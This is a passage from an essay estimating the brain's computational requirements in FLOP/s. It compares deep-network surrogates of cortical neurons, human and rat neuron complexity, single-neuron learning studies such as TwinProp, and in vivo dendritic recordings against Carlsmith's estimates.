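Running the other 70 billion neurons as Hodgkin-Huxley models would add less than 1e17 FLOP/s. The corrected total is below 1e21 FLOP/s but still 3,000 times the cap. It is calculated as if every cortical neuron were a large layer 5 pyramidal cell, though most are not.

A program could also skip silent inputs. Each input spike affects 128 first-layer units for 35 milliseconds, which takes 4,480 additions. At most about 16 spikes arrive per millisecond, so the first layer needs around 72,000 additions instead of 5.7 million multiply-adds. The later layers need as much computation as before, so the total falls by only about 60%, to roughly 1e20 for the cortex.

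The importance of millisecond precision is harder to judge. Carlsmith guessed that getting a neuron's firing rate right is enough in many contexts, though not all. Detailed models like Hay's are also deterministic. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) explains that modellers have to run ensembles of them to approximate how a real neuron's response varies from trial to trial. A network that matches the exact spikes of one deterministic model may therefore be doing arithmetic to reproduce details that a real neuron would not repeat.

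The simulated cell may also differ from a real one in ways no one has detected. Zanichelli and colleagues write that a neuron model's usefulness depends on how well measurements constrain its parameters, however complex the model is. Experimenters can't check the model's spikes directly because they don't control all of a real neuron's synapses. Any undetected differences could make the estimate too high or too low.

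The brain's energy use also suggests that its neurons do less than the equivalent of 2e21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith estimates that the brain uses at most about 2e20 molecules of ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, per second. At 2e21 FLOP/s, neurons would get ten FLOPs out of each molecule. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules for the equivalent of one FLOP, which would limit it to 2e19 FLOP/s. This is an expert's judgement, not a physical law, but if it is right, most of the seven-layer network's arithmetic reflects an inefficient way of imitating the cell.

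Beniaguev and colleagues had themselves warned that the size of their network was an upper bound on the cell's complexity, since training might have missed a much smaller network that works equally well. They had tried only two kinds of network and thought others would likely be more compact. They released their simulated inputs and outputs to help people search for smaller networks.

### The same cell with 8,104 parameters

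Three years later, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, used that data to find a far smaller model. The seven-layer network has no memory, so at every step it has to process a long stretch of past input again. The new model, or ELM neuron, has about 20 memory units that carry information forward. Each one is updated every millisecond:

$$m_t = \kappa\, m_{t-1} + \lambda(1-\kappa)\,\Delta m_t, \qquad \kappa = e^{-\Delta t/\tau}$$

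Here $\tau$ is the unit's timescale, which the model learns. With a timescale of 25 milliseconds, a unit loses about 4% of its value per step. A small network with one hidden layer computes the update $\Delta m_t$ from the current synaptic inputs and the old memory values. The factor $\lambda$ lets the memory change quickly.

This version used about 53,000 parameters to reach an AUC of 0.991, the level Beniaguev's group had proposed as good enough. The convolutional network had needed about 10 million. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network that also has a memory, needed 266,000, so much of the reduction comes from having a memory at all.

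Spieler and colleagues then gave the model 45 branches, each of which adds up the weighted inputs of 100 neighbouring synapses and passes the sum to the small network. An input can appear on more than one branch. This Branch-ELM met the standard with 8,104 parameters, and a smaller version scored 0.9915 with 5,329. The branches only work with information about which synapses are neighbours, which anyone simulating a known cell would have. Performance dropped when the researchers scrambled that information.

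The paper gives no total for a brain. If the computer uses each parameter once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition, the rough totals for the models are as follows.

| Model of the layer 5 cell | Parameters | FLOP/s per cell | 1e11 neurons | 16 billion cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | about 9.2 million | 2e10 | 2e21 | 3e20 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 5e8 | 5e19 | 9e18 |
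| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 1e8 | 1e19 | 2e18 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | 2e7 | 2e18 | 3e17 |

The Branch-ELM needs about a thousandth of the compute of the convolutional network. Its compute can be reduced further because 4,500 of its parameters are synaptic weights, which are needed only when a spike arrives. The remaining 3,600 or so parameters take about 7e6 FLOP/s per cell, only six times the figure for a single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model. For 16 billion cortical neurons, that comes to about 1e17 FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's cap.

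The reservation about a better search was correct, by a factor of a thousand or more. The result also fits the tree argument fairly well, since the inputs to each branch add almost linearly and the nonlinear part is small. The network is not literally a tree, because all 45 branches feed into each of the 40 hidden units.

The simplest neuron models fit the same data poorly. When Spieler and colleagues fitted a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron to the cell, it reached an AUC of only 0.91, which means it misordered about nine pairs in a hundred, while the Branch-ELM misordered fewer than one. Training may explain part of the gap, since they suspected that the fitted neurons never reached their spiking threshold. But their own model also did badly, at about 0.93, when they gave it a single memory unit and had it add its inputs linearly. Accurate predictions required 10 to 20 memory units. If the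 brain's tasks require this precision, Carlsmith's default of 1e15 FLOP/s is too low, even though the cap is roughly right.

Several groups have since built surrogates for other purposes. NOBLE uses a single network to predict the voltage responses of many fitted models of a neuron, and *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* extends NOBLE from one neuron to a whole cell type. *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (2026) describes a model that learns the full range of voltages a cell might produce in response to a given current, which could help with trial-to-trial variability. This model provides little information about dendrites because its input is one injected current, not thousands of synaptic inputs.

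### Human and rat neurons

All of these estimates for the layer 5 cell come from a rat, and human neurons may be harder to imitate. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, compared the two species in a 2024 preprint, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study under a new title in July 2026. Beniaguev, Segev and London are among its authors. Instead of looking for the smallest network that could imitate each cell, they gave every cell the same three-layer convolutional network and measured how well it did. They converted the AUC into a "functional complexity index":

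$$FCI = \frac{\log_{10}\big(1000\,(1 - AUC)\big)}{\log_{10}\big(1000\,(1-0.9)\big)}$$

The index is 0 for an excellent fit (AUC of 0.999) and 1 for a poor fit (AUC of 0.9). The sample was 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells, three of each species from each of four depths in the cortex. The researchers simulated each cell from its reconstructed shape and adjusted the inputs so that every cell fired about once a second.

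The human cells averaged 0.3803 and the rat cells 0.2244. In the group's data release, *FCI neuron TCNs*, the simplest human cell scored 0.3146 and the most complex rat cell 0.2510, so the two ranges do not overlap. The index is logarithmic. Converted back to error rates, the averages mean that the network put about 0.58% of pairs in the wrong order for a typical human cell, roughly twice the 0.28% for a typical rat cell.

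Steigman (2026), in *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, a news release from the Hebrew University, presented this as evidence that human neurons are "significantly more complex information-processing units". Human neurons are harder to imitate in these simulations, and the ranking is fairly robust, since Aizenbud and colleagues got nearly the same order with networks of other depths. A 2025 review, *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, reports that a human cell was harder to fit than a rat cell at every depth tried. These results don't show whether a neuron can use this complexity to perform tasks.

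The size of the difference depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions about synapses. Based on earlier measurements, they gave the human cells stronger NMDA currents with a steeper response to voltage. When they gave every cell rat synapses, the gap was much smaller, though the human cells still scored higher on average, mainly because of their larger dendritic trees. Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues (2022) found that human neurons generate fewer NMDA spikes than rodent neurons, and attributed this to the human neurons' thicker dendrites. If that holds generally, the simulated gap is probably too large. The simulated dendrites also had no sodium or calcium channels, because well-tested models of those channels in human dendrites are rare. Adding these channels could change the scores of both species.

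The index can't be converted into FLOP/s. The three-layer network reached an AUC above 0.992 on all 24 cells, so it met the standard used for the layer 5 cell even on the human neurons. But the network was large. Its released files are about 59 megabytes each, which at four bytes per weight suggests nearly 15 million weights, more than the original seven-layer network had. The ELM neuron showed that a large convolutional network can be a very inefficient way to imitate a neuron. If a human neuron needed ten times as many parameters as the Branch-ELM, simulating 16 billion such neurons would take about 3e18 FLOP/s, which is above Carlsmith's cap but hundreds of times less than 1e21.

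## What a single neuron can do, and what recordings show

The computation needed to predict a neuron can be very different from the useful work the neuron does. Carlsmith's hurricane is hard to predict but does no useful computation. Other things do a useful job that is much simpler than their physics. The crystal in a quartz watch vibrates tens of thousands of times a second, and simulating those vibrations in detail would take a lot of arithmetic. But the crystal's job is to keep time, which a computer can do with one addition per second. If neurons are like this, even the Branch-ELM does far more arithmetic than the brain's tasks require.

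It is also possible that neurons use most of their complexity. One way to test this is to train a single neuron on a task and compare it with artificial networks of known size.

### The digit test

Beniaguev, Segev and London proposed a test of this kind, in which they would use their surrogate network to teach the simulated cell to classify handwritten digits. Carlsmith thought success would be very strong evidence that a single neuron can do a lot of useful computation. Christiano doubted that the test could succeed.

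Recognising handwritten digits is an easier test than it sounds. On MNIST, the standard collection of 784-pixel digit images, a linear classifier gets roughly nine in ten right by giving every pixel a weight and adding up the results. A point neuron can do the same. A neuron that recognises digits therefore provides evidence about dendrites only if it beats a linear classifier, and the evidence is better if the neuron loses that advantage when researchers disable its dendrites.

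Jones and Kording, in *Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?* (2020), tested artificial networks shaped like a dendritic tree. Signals from the pixels merged on their way to the soma, and each junction applied a simple nonlinear function. A "k-tree" had k of these trees, all receiving the same image, much as one real neuron can make several synapses on another. They compared how well these networks, a linear classifier, and a fully connected network of similar size sorted images into two classes. The trees could learn such tasks, and they did better when the same input reached several branches.

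A tree like this takes about 3,100 FLOPs per image, allowing one multiplication for each of its 784 inputs and three operations at each of the 783 junctions where two signals merge. Thirty-two such trees take about 100,000 FLOPs per image. At ten images a second, that is 1e6 FLOP/s, slightly less than a single Hodgkin-Huxley compartment needs. However, Jones and Kording assumed that branches apply these functions, so their result shows only what a neuron could do if its dendrites worked that way.

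In *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, researchers trained a simulated layer 5 cell with the perceptron rule, an old learning method for units that add up their inputs. When all the synapses were close to the soma, the cell could learn to classify about as many patterns as a simple perceptron. This is little evidence about the cell's limits, because the rule treats the neuron as linear and cannot search for useful interactions in the dendrites. Beniaguev (2023) later tried to use the surrogate network to teach a realistic neuron XOR, which no point neuron can compute. In XOR, the correct answer is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is active.

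### TwinProp

The most ambitious attempt so far is *What can a neuron compute*, a June 2026 preprint. It introduces a training method called TwinProp and applies it to a detailed model of a rat's layer 5 pyramidal cell.

TwinProp relies on a "digital twin", a deep network that imitates the cell with millisecond accuracy. To train the cell, the researchers need to know how a small change in each synapse would affect the cell's output. This is hard to work out from the detailed simulation, but backpropagation can calculate it for the twin. TwinProp uses the result to adjust each synapse's strength and its location on the dendrites, and the detailed simulation can then run with the new settings. By moving synapses, TwinProp can put inputs that need to interact on the same branch.

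The trained cell classified natural images and sounds in tasks such as telling cats from dogs and recognising spoken words. *What can a neuron compute* describes its accuracy as "remarkably high" and significantly better than that of a perceptron or a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The cell also learned XOR, randomly chosen logical functions and 10-bit parity, which means deciding whether an odd number of ten inputs are active.

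Parity is a demanding test of nonlinearity because changing any one input reverses the answer. A unit that counts the active inputs and compares the total with a threshold gets at most 638 of the 1,024 possible patterns (62%) right, so the cell did something that adding up inputs can't do.

Removing the dendritic nonlinearities, including those of the NMDA receptors, or collapsing the dendritic structure markedly reduced performance. As the tasks became harder, the cell relied on nonlinear effects across more of its dendrites. These results matter most for the compute estimate because removing NMDA receptors had also made the cell much easier to imitate in the original surrogate study. At least some of what makes the neuron hard to predict is useful for tasks, so the comparison with a hurricane can't be entirely right.

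TwinProp serves the purpose of the digit test, since it used natural images, which are usually harder than digits, and had the right kind of controls. But the neuron is simulated, and gradient-based training is good at exploiting peculiarities of a simulation that real cells may not share. The researchers found the solutions robust to noise, which makes them less likely to depend on very fine details.

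The training method is also not biological. A real synapse has no digital twin from which to calculate its changes, and it can't move freely around the dendritic tree. *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation* (2021) proposed a way for synapses to learn to use dendrites, but noted that researchers had yet to establish whether neurons can learn computations that take advantage of dendritic physiology. For Carlsmith's question, it matters whether neurons in the brain ever have settings like these, however they acquired them.

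There is some evidence that real neurons can compute more than a weighted sum. Techno-Science's *Biological neurons are more skilled at logic than expected* describes an experiment in which French researchers used laser beams to release glutamate, an excitatory transmitter, at chosen places on isolated neurons. Some stimulation patterns stood for shapes and others for colours. The neurons responded only to the right combinations of shape and colour, which no single linear unit can do. However, a computer needs only a few operations for a task this small.

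### How much useful work is that?

To estimate the useful work in parity, one can count the operations in a small artificial network that does the same thing. *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?* (2022) describes one, borrowed from a 2017 paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, that finds the parity of any whole number up to $C$ with $3C/2$ hidden ReLU units. For ten inputs, that means 15 units. Counting the active inputs takes nine additions, each hidden unit takes a subtraction and a ReLU, and combining the results takes about 29 more operations:

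$$9 + 15 \times 2 + 29 = 68 \text{ FLOPs}$$

A neuron that computed 10-bit parity ten times a second would do the equivalent of about 700 FLOP/s, so a brain of 1e11 such neurons would need only 7e13 FLOP/s. The smallest surrogate of the layer 5 cell needs about 7e6 FLOP/s, 10,000 times as much as one of these neurons, even when it skips silent synapses.

This is a low estimate of what a neuron can do, because parity is hard to learn but very easy to compute by counting. Random logical functions have a similar problem as a measure of computational work. They have no pattern to exploit, but a computer can look up their outputs in a stored table with almost no arithmetic.

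Image classification is probably a better guide, although the compute it implies depends on how large a network is needed to match the neuron. If the network needs 100 hidden units, each connected to 1,278 inputs (the number in Beniaguev's simulated cell), one classification takes about 260,000 FLOPs, and ten per second take 2.6e6 FLOP/s. For 16 billion cortical neurons, the total is about 4e16 FLOP/s, below Carlsmith's cap of 1e17. With 1,000 hidden units, it would be about 4e17, above the cap.

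The width of 100 and the rate of ten outputs a second are both assumptions. If the exact timing of a neuron's spikes carries information, the neuron produces many more than ten outputs a second. Still, the tasks in the TwinProp study do not seem to require anywhere near the 2e10 FLOP/s per neuron of the first surrogate network. The tasks also show only what a neuron can do after training designed to maximize its performance, so recordings are needed to show what neurons normally do in the brain.

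### Branches in living animals

In 2017, Moore and colleagues reported that dendrites in the cortex of freely moving rats produced spikes five to ten times as often as cell bodies typically do. Their electrodes could resolve events shorter than a millisecond, but they did not record from the cell body of the same neuron, so the experiment could not show how each dendritic spike affected it.

More spikes do not necessarily require much more computation. A simulation that updates every dendritic subunit at every time-step does the same amount of computation no matter how often they spike. The spike rate does matter for a program that skips inactive subunits. If each of 100 subunits spikes ten times a second and stays active for 20 milliseconds each time, about 20 are active at a time. At 10 FLOPs per update, this gives 2e16 FLOP/s for the brain, the same as the earlier estimate based on sparse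 synaptic input.

A high spike rate also doesn't show that branches do anything different from the soma. Spikes from the soma can travel back into the dendrites, which makes the activity of the two hard to separate, as The Transmitter explains. To address this problem, Attila Losonczy's group imaged voltage along the dendrites and somas of individual hippocampal neurons in mice while the mice ran through virtual environments in search of rewards. The group released the data as *Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons* (2026). Many of the recorded neurons are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location.

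Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power* summarises the results. In familiar surroundings, the dendrites mostly did the same as the soma. When the researchers moved the reward, the soma adjusted quickly, but some dendrites kept traces of the old activity. In a completely new environment, some dendrites began to represent the new location before the soma, which did so only after repeated exploration. Losonczy suggested that the branches may work as local "memory devices", and his university, UT Southwestern (2026), described them as minicomputers.

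The headline overstates the evidence. The experiment shows that branches can carry different information from the soma, which is a problem for point-neuron models, but it does not measure how many operations a branch performs. The branches' activity matters to the compute estimate only if it eventually changes the cell's output. The soma's delayed response suggests that it does, perhaps by guiding learning. But changes that take several runs through an environment require few updates. If each of 1e11 neurons had 100 branches, and each branch had a memory that took 10 FLOPs to update once a second, all the updates together would need only 1e14 FLOP/s.

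Another study of the same type of neuron found less independence. Raus Balind, Lükő and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons*, measured calcium in the soma and in the dendrites on one side of the cell while mice navigated a virtual environment. Dendritic activity was generally synchronous with activity in the soma, though less so farther from it. They also found fast calcium events that were much stronger in the dendrites than in the soma. The two studies are compatible, since Losonczy's group also found that dendrites and soma usually matched in familiar places. Their methods also differ, and calcium imaging misses small voltage changes below the spiking threshold, including those through which inhibition may control a branch (*Voltage imaging as a window into neural computation*, a 2026 review).

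In October, a Chinese team led by Xu Ninglong published a further study in *Science*. In *Researchers Find That Single Neurons Can Also Perform "Intelligent Computation"*, Dong (2026) reports for the news agency Xinhua that a single neuron's dendrites can carry out key steps of a computation that supports flexible behaviour. If so, dendrites contribute to the kind of task Carlsmith cares about, though it remains unclear how much arithmetic a computer would need to carry out those steps.

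### Simple models of recorded activity

Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, reached a very different conclusion about most neurons. Lynn's model predicts whether a neuron is active from the activity of others:

$$P(y=1) = \sigma\left(b + \sum_i w_i x_i\right)$$

Each $x_i$ is 1 if another neuron is active and 0 if not, $w_i$ is its weight, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. This is an ordinary artificial neuron. Lynn derived it as the most random model that matches how the neuron's activity depends on each input separately. It therefore includes no interactions between inputs, and would have no power to predict the output of a neuron that computed XOR.

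Lynn applied the model to existing calcium recordings. For 1,485 neurons in the mouse hippocampus, the model needed 214 inputs for a typical neuron and explained over 90% of the variability in that neuron's activity. Fifteen inputs explained half. For 11,445 neurons in the visual cortex, 108 inputs explained 91%. The model also correctly predicted 99.85% of the three-way correlations in the hippocampus, although it used only pairwise correlations to set the weights.

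If the model captured what a neuron does, simulating it would take very little computation. Adding 214 inputs 30 times a second, the rate of the hippocampal recording, takes about 6,400 FLOP/s, or 6e14 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons. But the model calculates each neuron's activity from the activity of other neurons in the same time window, which a simulation of the whole brain would not yet have computed. The formula describes recorded activity well, but it can't generate that activity without a further rule.

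A more serious problem is that Lynn did not observe synaptic inputs. An algorithm selected as "inputs" whichever neurons best predicted the cell's activity, whether or not they had a synapse on it. Suppose that two neighbouring neurons both compute XOR on the same two signals. A model with a single weight could then predict each neuron's activity perfectly from the other's, even though no linear unit can compute XOR. Lynn acknowledges that the weights may reflect shared influences from unobserved neurons, and found that the model neurons could lose nearly 90% of their inputs with little loss of information, as one would expect if many neurons carried similar signals.

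The results for the worm *C. elegans* fit this concern. The recording covered 128 neurons, nearly the whole brain, so it included most of the cells that could be a neuron's real inputs, but far fewer neighbours with similar activity. The model used five inputs for a typical neuron and explained only 62% of the variability. The rest could come from interactions between inputs, from delays or from noise. Worm neurons may also differ from mouse neurons.

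Time resolution is another limitation. Each recording window lasted 33 milliseconds in the hippocampus, about 590 in the worm and 667 in the visual cortex. Many dendritic events would begin and end within one window. Lynn's results are good evidence that neurons' slower activity is simple to describe, but they can't show whether the timing of each spike depends on a complicated process.

| Recordings | What they measured | Time resolution | Synaptic inputs |
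|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Voltage at single dendrites | Under 1 ms | Not measured |
| Losonczy's group | Voltage along dendrites and at the soma | Fast enough to follow voltage | Not measured |
| Raus Balind and colleagues | Calcium in dendrites and soma | Limited by slow calcium signals | Not measured |
| Lynn | Calcium in up to 11,445 cells | 33 to 667 ms | Inferred from other cells |

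None of these methods records both the spikes arriving at a neuron's synapses and the spikes it sends out, so none directly measures the firing decision. The dendrite studies show that a neuron contains more than one simple unit. This is compatible with Lynn's study, which suggests that much of the extra complexity is not visible in the activity of the population.

### The success of simple units

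Artificial networks give another reason to doubt that complicated neurons are necessary. Their units are largely interchangeable and do little more than multiply, add and apply a simple function. In theory, such units are enough for any computation. *Gradient estimation in dendritic reinforcement learning* notes that a suitable network of spiking point neurons can simulate a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program, if one assumes infinite precision and no noise. The practical evidence has become much stronger since Carlsmith wrote in 2020. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, open since the late 1970s, is whether certain quantities, such as the permanent of a matrix, are too hard to calculate with a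 reasonable number of additions and multiplications.

This makes it difficult to argue that advanced reasoning needs units with active dendrites. But it doesn't show how many simple units it takes to replace one neuron. If a cortical neuron does the work of a thousand ReLUs, a network needs a thousand ReLUs to match it. Brains and chips also face different constraints. A brain has to grow and feed every cell and connect it with slow, bulky wiring, so doing more computation inside each neuron may be efficient. On a chip, it may be easier to add more simple units.

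The total computation that a successful AI system uses is more useful for answering Carlsmith's question. If a system could perform every cognitive task that a person can, the FLOP/s needed to run it would be enough to match human performance on those tasks, however much computation it takes to simulate a neuron. A proof in one branch of mathematics covers only some of those tasks.
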